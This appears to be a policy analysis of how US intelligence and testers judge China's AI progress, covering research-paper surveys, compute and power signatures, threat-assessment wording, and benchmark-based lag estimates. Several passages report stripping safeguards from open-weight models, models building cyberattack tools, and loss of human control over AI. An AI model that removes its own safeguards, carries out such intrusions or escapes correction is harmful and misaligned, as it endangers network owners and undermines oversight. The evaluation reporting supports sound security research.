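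Researchers leave traces in conference programmes, job advertisements and university web pages, and agencies can also recruit them as human sources. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, reported a large rise in the Chinese government's recruitment of AI scientists in the United States, according to George Washington University's national security news site. A government's recruitment of scientists can indicate what its program lacks. Headcounts are less useful, since a hundred ordinary engineers may matter less than one person who knows how to keep a large training run from failing. Patents are also of limited use, because they show what a company wants to protect in public, usually after a delay of about 18 months, and a laboratory can keep its best training methods as trade secrets.

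### Reading the papers

Outsiders have studied scientific papers more systematically than any other output. William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, now works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), he and three colleagues tested whether Chinese scientists who claimed to be working towards general AI were really doing such research.

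Researchers in one study listed abilities that AI then lacked or was weak in, such as common sense, memory and learning from few examples, and sorted them into a dozen topics. For each topic they wrote search terms in Chinese and English and checked that the translations were phrases scientists actually use. They searched academic databases and the internet for these terms and found about 500 papers from 2018 to 2022. They removed papers that were purely neuroscience and scored the rest. A paper got two points if an expert judged it significant, and one point each for a highly ranked journal, national funding, frequent citations and many downloads. About a third of the papers reached the required three points.

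The team then searched for other work by the researchers who wrote those papers, which turned up about 130 more. They also followed funding codes, bibliographies, institute websites and the names of leading scientists. Chinese names slowed them down, because many different names look the same in the Latin alphabet. For 30% of the first authors in English-language journals, they couldn't work out the Chinese characters in the name. After several rounds of pruning, they had 850 papers.

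Analysts concluded from the papers that China was researching general AI, as it claimed. More than 2,000 authors had contributed, so the work didn't depend on a few enthusiasts. Most of it was done in Beijing, and foreign scientists helped but didn't lead it. Sixty-six papers had at least one author who listed an American affiliation.

The collection is good evidence that the research exists, but weak evidence of how large a part of Chinese AI it was, because the team deliberately excluded thousands of papers on driverless cars, face recognition and other routine uses. It also can't show whether China was ahead of anyone, since the team didn't collect American papers for comparison. Experts made the final choices, and the team acknowledges that nobody outside it could reproduce them.

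Two of the findings are weaker than they look. The team wrote that five Beijing institutions accounted for 587 papers, or 70% of the collection. That number adds together the institutions' separate totals, so it counts a paper twice if its scientists came from two of them, and the true share is probably lower. The team was also reassured that leading scientists from CSET's earlier research turned up again. But it had searched for papers by scientists from that research, so some of them were bound to turn up.

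The bigger problem was the choice of topics. The study looked mostly for research inspired by the human brain, and large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, were "not a specific focus". Those models led to the frontier systems of 2026. The study did warn that its assumed path might not be the quickest one. An agency that picks its indicators early can end up measuring the wrong research, even if it measures carefully.

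An earlier CSET study shows that even experienced readers miss things. For *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues built a prototype monitoring system and found signs that Xiamen University was returning to research on general AI, years after another survey had dropped the university from its list. But they overlooked Wuhan, although a school at Wuhan University had published more AI papers in Chinese journals in 2015 than any other institution. They had also set aside as an outlier a $10.2 million government grant to a brain-mapping project there, which was more than 85 times the average for the grants they were tracking. They noticed Wuhan's importance only after the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei had announced plans for a general AI platform in the city.

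None of that evidence was secret. A larger staff might have found it, and software can now read far more Chinese papers than four people could. But neither more staff nor software would help an agency assess work that a laboratory doesn't publish.

### Released and secret models

A model that anyone can download is the easiest output of a foreign AI program to test. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Andrew Lohn (2026) said that American companies had lost the lead in open models to Chinese companies, so analysts have plenty of Chinese models to test. They can run a model on their own machines, where the developer can't see the questions, and write new questions whose answers the model can't have learned in training. They can also retrain it to remove its refusals and see what it would do for someone with bad intentions.

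These tests show the minimum that a foreign laboratory can do, and they may miss abilities that nobody thought to look for. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines a Chinese model whose published scores on cyberattacks look unimpressive. Within days of its release, security experts discover that it can find unknown software flaws as well as the best American system. An agency wouldn't need spies to learn this, but by then criminals would have the model too.

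The downloaded file also contains the model's parameters, which analysts can count to check a compute estimate. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trained on 20 trillion tokens would have needed about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters at a time, the calculation includes only those in use. The file doesn't show how many tokens the developer used, so that number has to come from the company or a source inside it. If the result is far beyond what the company's known chips could do, the company may have hidden chips, rented some abroad or exaggerated the token count.

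Testing a company's released models tells an agency little about the ones it keeps private. Lohn argues that Chinese companies are competing for reach by offering free models that are good enough for many purposes and cheaper to develop. A company with that strategy might release a modest model because customers want it, or because it has nothing better, and tests would give the same result in both cases. This is one reason the size of China's lag is hard to estimate from public models.

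To learn about unreleased models, an agency needs human sources, intercepted messages or access to the company's computers. A leaked transcript of remarks by Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, gives an idea of what such reporting might look like. It covered Huawei's systems, DeepSeek's computing resources and how DeepSeek trains its models. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* checked several of these claims against technical papers and supply-chain data. It also considered whether the Chinese company Meituan could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, as it claimed. An intelligence analyst would do the same checking and would also ask who wanted the transcript to get out, since a founder who knows exactly how many chips the company has may still have a reason to complain of a shortage.

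### The comparison with nuclear programs

Much of what American agencies have learned from decades of tracking nuclear weapons programs doesn't transfer to AI. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and can detect from traces in dust, and seismometers can pick up a test explosion from thousands of kilometres away. A finished AI model is a file, which a laboratory can copy or move without leaving any physical trace. Testing it produces no signal that can be detected from a distance, and the building where it was trained may look exactly like an ordinary commercial data center.

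The end point is also much vaguer for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear analysts know what a bomb is and which steps lead to one. Hannas and colleagues noted that lists of indicators exist for weapons of mass destruction, but no ready-made list existed for general AI because nobody agreed on the goal and there were no precedents. Estimating the probability of general AI from indicators is therefore a separate and harder problem.

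AI has some helpful physical signatures. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest chips. They think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today. These suppliers are all in the United States or friendly countries, so the US government can ask them for records. It can't expect records from Huawei's Chinese suppliers, which will matter more as their output grows.

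Power use is the other useful signature. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). At that rate, the 20,000 chips in the worked example would draw about 26 megawatts. Satellites can easily detect a site that size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, though it missed all four of the smaller ones. A facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container. High power use alone doesn't identify AI, since cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also run day and night. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts.

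These results assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that with deliberate concealment, a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though the upper end would be difficult to hide. They add that intelligence agencies may have methods that open research doesn't reflect. A state could put the chips underground and power them with a reactor like those on aircraft carriers, some of which produce over 100 megawatts. It could also split the training among many small sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes as increasingly successful. Baker and colleagues propose borrowing a practice from nuclear inspectors, who check a plant's design for hidden rooms. Such inspections require the host's permission, which an intelligence agency rarely has.

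The power signature for a given amount of computing is also shrinking. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continues for three years, the work that now takes 130 megawatts will take about 32, before any savings from better algorithms.

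## Do the annual threat assessments treat AI as decisive or as one threat among many?

The annual threat assessment is the main public document in which the whole intelligence community gives its view of AI. The March 2026 assessment calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century", but it also covers drug cartels, migration, missiles and the Arctic, and it is more specific about several of those subjects than about AI.

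### Four editions, 2023 to 2026

The 2023 edition hardly mentions AI. ODNI based it on information up to January 18 of that year, seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a section called "Developments in Technology", ODNI names AI once, alongside biotechnology, as a field spreading faster than companies and governments can "shape norms, protect privacy, and prevent dangerous outcomes". The chapter on China has one sentence about AI, a warning that the country is rapidly improving its AI and data analysis and might use them beyond its borders.

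That year, ODNI reported that China had 173 leading supercomputers as of June 2022, compared with 128 in the United States, and that China might also have two very fast machines it hadn't officially acknowledged. Supercomputers are also used for work besides AI, such as modelling weather and weapons, so the count is a poor measure of AI progress.

The next edition, ODNI (2024), came out on March 11, 2024. It now had about 200 words on AI in a section called "Disruptive Technology", as well as sentences in the foreword and in the chapters on China and Russia. ODNI wrote that AI was moving "into its industrial age" and warned of deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio), misinformation, AI-written computer viruses and new chemical weapons. China's armed forces were researching AI for guiding missiles and identifying targets. The agencies also wrote three sentences on a benefit of AI, which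 could speed up the search for new medicines. They repeated the warning that technology was spreading too fast, but they no longer mentioned "dangerous outcomes" and now worried about norms on civil liberties, privacy and ethics.

ODNI organised most of its 2025 report by country, so there was no technology chapter, but the pages on China were the most informative on AI of any edition. ODNI assessed that China "almost certainly" (at least 95%) had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, and that its armed forces "probably" planned to use large language models to create fake news and imitate people. It also assessed that Chinese factories could make fairly advanced 7-nanometre chips, but would struggle to make good ones in large numbers without the newest chip-printing machines.

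The table compares the four editions. The word counts are approximate.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI appears | "Developments in Technology"; one sentence under China | "Disruptive Technology"; foreword; China and Russia | China and Russia | Its own heading under "Technological Challenges"; foreword; brief mentions under warfare and China |
| Length of main passages | One sentence, shared with biotechnology | 200 words | 115 words on China, 100 on Russia | 370 words |
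| View of China | Rapidly improving its AI | A world leader in surveillance and in voice and image recognition | The same, with a strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030 | The most capable competitor, which aims to lead by 2030 |
| Estimative words near AI | "Likely", about breakthroughs from combined technologies | "Likely" and "probably", about breakthroughs and repression | "Almost certainly" and "probably", about China's and Russia's plans | None |
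| AGI | Not in the technology section | Not in the technology section | No mention | No mention |
| Loss of control | Unspecified "dangerous outcomes" | "Unintended consequences", mostly from misuse | No mention | Humans must keep control, with no estimate of the risk |

Of these four editions, only the 2026 one makes technology a main chapter and gives AI its own heading. The contents pages for 2023 and 2024 also list technology sections, and the 2023 section covered semiconductors, as the 2026 one does. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, an analysis for the British research institute BISI, was therefore wrong to write that the 2026 report had a section on technological challenges "for the first time".

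The technology chapter also moved up, and now comes directly after the chapter on threats to the American homeland and before those on war, hacking and weapons of mass destruction. In 2023 and 2024 the agencies warned that the order of topics did not necessarily indicate their importance, but they dropped this warning in 2025 and 2026. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (SSCI) that the structure followed the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy. AI's position may therefore reflect the White House's interests as much as the analysts' judgment of its importance.

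The 2026 edition gives AI more prominence but contains less information about China. It no longer mentions the Chinese military's plans for language models, the fields in which Chinese companies lead or the weaknesses of Chinese chip factories. Instead it lists China's general strengths: a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and foreign partnerships. The list omits theft and sanctions evasion, which the agencies named in 2025 as ways that China speeds up its technology. Officials may have classified more of the material, wanted to avoid irritating Beijing after Trump and Xi Jinping reached an agreement in October 2025, or given the drafting to different people.

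The agencies also changed how they framed AI. In 2023 and 2024 they mostly described it as a fast-moving technology that every government was struggling to manage. The 2025 assessment described it as something China and Russia were using against the United States. By 2026 the agencies were describing a contest for leadership, in which the main danger was that the United States might lose its lead.

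### What the 2026 passage claims

The best evidence that the agencies consider AI decisive is at the start of the technology chapter. They write that leadership in emerging technologies is "increasingly defining global power and influence", and that AI and quantum computing are at the centre of the competition. (A quantum computer uses the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems much faster than an ordinary computer.) ODNI then devotes 15 sentences to AI, and only the last two are mainly about China.

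Several of the 15 sentences would be hard to prove wrong. One is that AI's impact on all industries "will increase during the coming years". Another is that AI "has the potential" to help design weapons, influence hacking and the defence against it, and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. An official dividing a budget between these dangers would want to know which is most likely, but the passage has no estimative language to indicate that.

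The agencies don't explain their claim about first-mover advantage. The term comes from business, where the first company in a market may win customers who then find it inconvenient to switch. A country that leads in AI might gain in the same way, or might set technical standards that others have to follow, but rivals can eventually erode these advantages. Being first would clearly be decisive only if the leading country could use its best models to develop better ones, so that its lead kept growing. The next sentence in the assessment suggests the weaker kind of advantage, which rivals can erode, because it describes other powers' "robust progress" as already challenging American advantages.

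The agencies call China "the most capable competitor in the AI space". This ranks it above Russia and everyone else but doesn't show how far it is behind the United States. The phrase would be accurate whether Chinese laboratories were six weeks or three years behind. The agencies also mention "other global powers" building up their own AI industries, but China is the only one they name.

They also changed their wording about China's AI goal for 2030. In 2025 they judged that China almost certainly had a strategy to become the "most influential" AI power. In 2026 they wrote that China "aims" to become the global AI leader, without expressing a probability. The new wording sounds more certain, though the evidence may be no better, and it describes a slightly different goal. China could become the most influential AI power by supplying cheap models to most of the world, even if American companies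 still had the best ones.

The agencies address human control in two sentences. They call it "essential" that humans keep control of the machines and of how AI is used. They also write that AI's uses carry risks, and that careful engineering is needed to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment.

"Control" here could mean that a person approves what a weapon does, so that a drone doesn't choose its own targets. It could also mean that people can still correct or shut down an AI system that is pursuing goals of its own. AI safety researchers usually mean losing that ability when they write about loss of control. The second sentence comes straight after a list of uses in war, hacking and intelligence work, so the agencies probably meant mainly the first. In either case they are giving advice rather than an intelligence judgment, which would cover how control might fail, in whose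 systems, and how likely that is.

### Missiles, quantum computers and the Arctic

Comparing AI with the other subjects in the same document is a fairer test than reading the AI passage alone, because the same agencies wrote the whole document under the same secrecy rules.

The agencies' missile forecast can be checked against a count in 2035, whereas their statement that AI's impact will increase is too vague to check. They expect the threat to the American homeland to grow from more than 3,000 missiles now to more than 16,000 by 2035. These totals combine nuclear and conventional weapons from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan, and the agencies don't break them down by country or explain how they made the forecast.

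Although the assessment focuses on the next year, the agencies looked further ahead when they had a longer-term judgment to offer. Their missile forecast runs to 2035, nine years away. They also judged that Iran could have had a usable intercontinental missile by 2035 and that China and Russia would keep improving their missiles over the next five years.

A better defence is that missiles are easier to count than AI, because satellites can photograph silos and AI has no agreed unit. The agencies could still have published an estimate of China's AI chips, the electricity its data centres use or the time its models take to match American ones. Each estimate would have been uncertain, perhaps by a factor of two or more, but they could have given a range. They published counts of Chinese supercomputers in 2023, when they had much less reason to.

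The agencies were vague about when a "cryptographically relevant" quantum computer would arrive, but they described it as one that could break the encryption that now protects bank transfers, medical records and government secrets. Nobody has built one yet. This description sets a threshold because it identifies an event that would change the situation and explains what would follow. Officials can prepare by switching to new encryption, even without knowing when such a computer will arrive.

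The AI passage has no threshold of this kind, such as a model that can break into well-defended networks without human help or one that can do most of the work of designing its successor. Without a threshold, it is unclear what would count as China achieving its aim for 2030.

In the 2026 assessment, the agencies also used stronger language about quantum computing than about AI. They wrote that early developers of quantum computers will give their countries an "extraordinary technological advantage", but for AI they claimed only a first-mover advantage. If they treated any technology as decisive, it was quantum computers of a kind that doesn't exist yet.

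The list of top concerns for the homeland is further evidence that the agencies do not treat AI as decisive. It consists of organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. AI could come under competition between major powers, but the agencies did not name it. In the foreword, they expect AI and quantum computing to have "a significant impact on national security". A few sentences later, they warn against thinking that every problem is "of equal importance to the U.S.", but they do not say where AI ranks.

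The section on the Arctic, at about 420 words, is slightly longer than the one on AI, though length is a weak guide to importance because some subjects need more explanation. The Arctic section is also more concrete. It reports that Russia's Arctic fleet has 42 icebreakers, eight of them nuclear-powered, whereas the only numbers in the AI section are the year 2030 and the "21st" in "21st century".

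### What Gabbard told the senators

Gabbard's long opening statement to the Senate intelligence committee had about 200 words on AI. She told the committee that the statement conveyed the agencies' assessment, not her personal views, yet it differs from the written document in content and emphasis.

The document and Gabbard's statement differ most on hacking. The document's section on cyber threats doesn't mention AI, but Gabbard said that AI "will likely accelerate these threats" and that both hackers and defenders would increasingly use it to work faster and more effectively. She cited an August 2025 extortion operation that used an AI tool. If she was using "likely" in its official sense, she gave senators a probability about AI that isn't in the document.

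The document calls for humans to stay in control of the machines, but Gabbard also went further, speaking of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". That is closer to the idea of AI acting against people on its own, though "may" has no fixed probability and she gave no example. She added that the large-scale adoption of AI "poses serious risks".

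She left out most of the material on the race with China. She repeated that China was the most capable competitor, but didn't mention its aim for 2030, the American lead or the first-mover advantage. Her statement therefore made AI seem mainly a danger, while the document made it seem mainly a competition. Some of the difference may be an unintended result of keeping an opening statement short, but it suggests that the agencies had no single settled message about AI that every summary had to include.

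### How outsiders read the 2026 edition

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) described AI as a major subtheme of the report, much more prominent than in 2024 or 2025. That is accurate if judged by the heading and word count. The article also described AI as a "cross-cutting force" that shapes the threats from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorists.

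The agencies write that AI affects all domains, but they leave it out of most sections on specific threats, which suggests they don't treat it as a force that runs through all of them. The sections on terrorism, cyber threats, weapons of mass destruction, Russia, Iran and North Korea don't mention it. Outside the technology chapter and the foreword, AI appears in only two places. In the section on warfare, the agencies expect that drones combined with AI and commercial satellite images will let many armies find and track targets in real time. In the overview of China, they note that Beijing wants to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI. AI was more of a cross-cutting subject in the 2024 edition, which mentioned it in connection with Chinese missiles, Russian propaganda and the surveillance of dissidents.

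Defense One also noticed that the 2026 edition no longer mentioned AI's role in disinformation and election interference. At the hearing on the 2024 edition, three senior officials had raised the use of AI for propaganda or election interference. Burns, then the CIA's director, described AI-generated videos from the Arabian Peninsula that were meant to inspire attacks by individuals. In 2025 the agencies reported that pro-China accounts had used AI-generated news anchors to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion, and that Russia was making deepfakes to spread misinformation, conduct influence operations and stoke fear. Defense One mistakenly thought the 2025 report had left out the purpose of the Russian deepfakes. The 2026 edition still lists disinformation among Russia's tools, but doesn't connect it with AI.

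This use of AI is unlikely to have stopped within a year. Defense One linked the omission to the Trump administration and the Republican party, which had spent two years dismantling programs against misinformation. Gabbard's decision to break up ODNI's center on foreign influence fits that explanation. The agencies might instead have concluded that AI fakes work less well than people had feared, but that would have been worth reporting too. Either way, the space a threat gets in the public assessment depends on more than how dangerous the analysts think it is, so AI's new prominence may not mean that they consider it more dangerous.

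A more hawkish criticism came from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, Montgomery and Yang (2026) argued that American adversaries are counting on the United States to underestimate them, and that the assessment underestimates them. They thought it hedged on current hacking operations, the most likely form of a crisis over Taiwan, and Europe. Kozlowskyj similarly complained that the agencies had left out Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, Chinese operations that broke into American infrastructure and telephone networks. The 2025 edition had discussed both.

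Montgomery and Yang think the agencies play down threats, but they praised the technology chapter for treating AI and quantum computing as force multipliers, which make an adversary's existing operations more effective, and for connecting them to the defence of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Kozlowskyj saw the same connection. But the technology chapter never mentions critical infrastructure, and the cyber section, which does, doesn't mention AI. The connection is sensible, and Gabbard came close to making it in her statement, but readers of the document have to make it themselves.

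Kozlowskyj came closest to calling AI decisive, describing it as a "structural force" that changes competition between all countries at once. The agencies observed that making advanced chips domestically is a priority for the United States, China and other countries, but they didn't recommend that the United States make more. Kozlowskyj treats the observation as a recommendation, and so concludes that the Trump administration's cuts to federal research contradict its own intelligence. The cuts may well be a mistake for other reasons.

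One can also argue that the agencies should treat AI as one threat among many. People did everything on the agencies' list of AI uses before AI existed, including choosing military targets, designing weapons and breaking into networks. If AI only makes these activities faster or cheaper, the agencies should rank threats such as hackers and missiles, and mention AI as a reason some of them are getting worse. This approach is also more practical, because officials can defend a power station against hackers but can't do much about "AI" in general.

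The argument overlooks that a large enough drop in cost can matter more than a new kind of threat. If AI made a sophisticated attack ten times cheaper, many groups that could never have afforded one would be able to try. The argument also doesn't account for an AI system that causes harm without an adversary behind it, a possibility Gabbard raised. Nor does it describe the document very well, since agencies that saw AI mainly as a way to magnify other threats would have put it in the cyber section, where that effect is easiest to see.

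The wording of the 2026 edition therefore supports the view that AI is decisive more than its contents do. Its boldest sentences are about technology and global power in general. Wherever the agencies chose top concerns, made forecasts or described specific adversaries, they treated AI as one subject among many or left it out.

### What the public version can show about the secret one

All four editions end their forewords with an offer to give policymakers more information in a classified setting. The public text may contain only a small part of what the agencies think about AI, and outside readers cannot tell how much it leaves out.

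The public assessment's contents are more informative than its omissions. The congressional intelligence committees receive the assessment and can also read classified work, so their members would soon notice if the agencies publicly called China the most capable competitor while privately believing it was far behind some other country. The public statements about China are therefore probably a fair, if bland, version of the classified view.

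How much the silence about AGI shows depends on how willing the agencies are to discuss such things in public. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the agencies secretly believe AGI could arrive within five years. Suppose also that, if they did believe it, there would be only a 20% chance of their publishing it, and that they would never publish it otherwise. After finding nothing in the assessment, the reader should lower the 50% only slightly:

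(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

If the chance of publication were 80% instead, the same silence would lower the figure to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why two people can read the same document and draw different conclusions from it.

The agencies' record on other subjects suggests they are more willing to publish sensitive judgments than one might think. In 2023 they admitted that Russian hacking during the invasion of Ukraine had fallen short of what they expected. In 2024 they published their disagreement about the origin of COVID-19. The National Intelligence Council and four agencies thought natural exposure to an infected animal was most likely, while the Energy Department and the FBI favoured a laboratory incident. In 2026 they acknowledged that new technologies with both civilian and military uses make it harder for them to detect work on weapons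 of mass destruction.

The AI passage contains no admitted error, no dissent and no account of what the agencies can't find out. The agencies may all agree about AI, or they may have stated their views so generally that there was nothing to disagree with. An analyst who expects AGI in two years and one who expects it in decades could both have approved every sentence.

The agencies assess that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification. This shows that the agencies can publish specific judgments about Chinese leaders' intentions, even on a politically sensitive subject. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition contains a comparable judgment about whether those leaders are trying to build AGI.

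## How close does US intelligence think China is, and is China seeking AGI?

CIA leaders often speak about the technology race with China but have said very little publicly about how good Chinese AI is. John Ratcliffe, the director since early 2025, and his deputy, Michael Ellis, have discussed technology in several speeches and interviews, but neither appears to have given a public estimate of the gap between US and Chinese AI. Public numerical estimates come instead from former officials, Congress, outside analysts and the Commerce Department.

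### The CIA's public statements

Under William Burns, the previous director, the CIA mostly talked about what the race meant for its own work. Burns told a Senate hearing in March 2023 that the technology race would define the CIA's future, according to Reuters' *CIA future will be defined by US technology race with China* (2023). In a lecture that July, he described AI as the biggest change in spying methods since the Cold War, according to Global Government Forum's *‘We have to do it faster and better than they do’* (2023). Lakshmi Raman, then the CIA's director for AI, came closer to describing the Chinese program at a Politico summit, but her comment, "They are growing every which way," quoted in *CIA’s AI director says the new tech is our biggest threat*, could be true of almost any large AI program.

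Burns wrote in January 2024 that the share of the CIA's budget focused on China had more than doubled in two years, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. Spending is good evidence of priorities, but the figure covers all work on China, and Burns didn't say how much of it went to AI. That spring the agency's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, spoke of an "infinite race" with China over AI and other technology, according to The Washington Times (2024). Burns's deputy, David Cohen, was more cautious at a technology conference the same year, as GovCIO Media's *CIA* (2024) reported. He asked for "a little bit of humility" about what technology can do and observed that innovation had moved to private companies, but he was talking about technology in general, not about China's models.

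In an interview for Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025), Ellis called China an "existential threat" and said the CIA's top priority was to help American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" in AI, chips and other fields. This goal would make sense whether the American lead was large or small, so it doesn't show how close the CIA thinks China is.

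Two months later, Ellis told The Washington Times (2025) that the intelligence community had not historically monitored technological and economic targets well enough. The thin public record may therefore reflect gaps in what the agencies knew as well as secrecy. Ellis also said it was "still unclear" when AGI might arrive, and he described a race with China to "build, protect [and] govern AI faster". The newspaper itself wrote that China's government and industry are racing toward AGI, and readers could easily mistake that claim for the CIA's view.

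*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), the prepared text of the CIA director's June 2026 speech, has the most dramatic language. It compares the capabilities of frontier models to "digital nuclear weapons", a phrase from his talks with the president's advisers. The text doesn't say whether China has such models, which is surprising if Ratcliffe believes the comparison. It mentions China only once, to rank emerging technologies beside it as a top priority. Ratcliffe also said he couldn't predict how fast AI would advance.

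In September 2026 Ellis said competing with China required different intelligence targets, because much of the relevant information was now in the private sector. According to MeriTalk, he also said AI let attackers do in hours or minutes what used to take hundreds of hours of manual work. He named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the main hostile states in cyberspace, but he didn't compare their AI.

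Public statements on China's military use of AI are no more precise. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, listed drones, data processing, decision-making and "cognitive warfare" among China's military aims for AI, and judged that China was having "mixed success" in AI overall. Stokes (2024) had warned the same commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* that China's military uses of AI were "still shrouded in secrecy".

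### Estimates from a former adviser and from Congress

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser until January 2025, has been more forthcoming. He told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that the American lead at the frontier was "somewhere in the order of six months or so", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Sullivan received the most secret intelligence on the subject while in office, but by the time of the talk he was a professor and had been out of government for 21 months, long enough for several generations of models to come out. His figure is best read as a well-informed personal opinion.

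Sullivan credited the lead largely to chips. He said China makes only about 4% as many as Nvidia, but smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%. The 4% figure is close to Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei. The 40% figure is much harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's data, which put about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States. If Sullivan meant 40% of the American total, Chinese companies would need about 29% of the world's compute, so they would have to rent nearly twice as much abroad as China has at home. He may have meant a different measure, such as a share of one year's chips.

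DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025 surprised many policymakers, but Sullivan said in PBS's *Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026) that his staff had written him regular memos about the company for "well more than a year" beforehand. The memos came from his own team, not necessarily from an intelligence agency, and as a former official he has an obvious reason to remember himself as well informed.

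The boldest claim from people with some access to classified material came from Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in a joint report in November that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. The chairmen had received classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex. Another annex covers the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force.

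Their public evidence concerned Zhipu's newest open-weight model. In September an American AI developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, so it may not be a neutral judge. A five-month lag is also only slightly shorter than a six-month one. The change was that anyone could now download a model with these abilities and, for a few thousand dollars, strip out its safeguards. Even if the lag stays the same, a new danger can appear suddenly when the models cross a capability threshold.

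### How testers turn scores into months

The government's most detailed public estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models and is not part of the intelligence community. According to NIST, its parent agency, Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to assess "the state of international AI competition".

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. The method comes from school examinations. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is:

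P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. DeepSeek V4 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

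CAISI scores models' ability on a scale where each additional 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. That 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The gap varied enormously between tests.

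| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing problems in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% (estimated) |

The mathematics test was too easy to separate the models. PortBench is more informative because CAISI hasn't published it, so no developer could have trained a model on its questions. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 matched American models that were only two months old, while CAISI's tests put it eight months behind.

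CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI committed to a set of tests before seeing the results. But its mission includes advancing American leadership in AI, and outsiders can't rerun the tests it kept secret. It also compared only publicly released models, so its eight-month figure doesn't account for unreleased models from either country.

Two months later the lag looked shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier. In hacking, it matched one from four months earlier. CAISI still found it much weaker than the best American models, and it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 80% for Mythos Preview.

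Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which showed how misleading a single ranking can be. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. A week later, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models had to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target program in 41 attempts, while the leading models did so 20 times on average.

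The voters and the testers could both be right, because writing answers people like and breaking into a network are different skills. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so this doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected bank, but a small company with weak security would have reason to worry.

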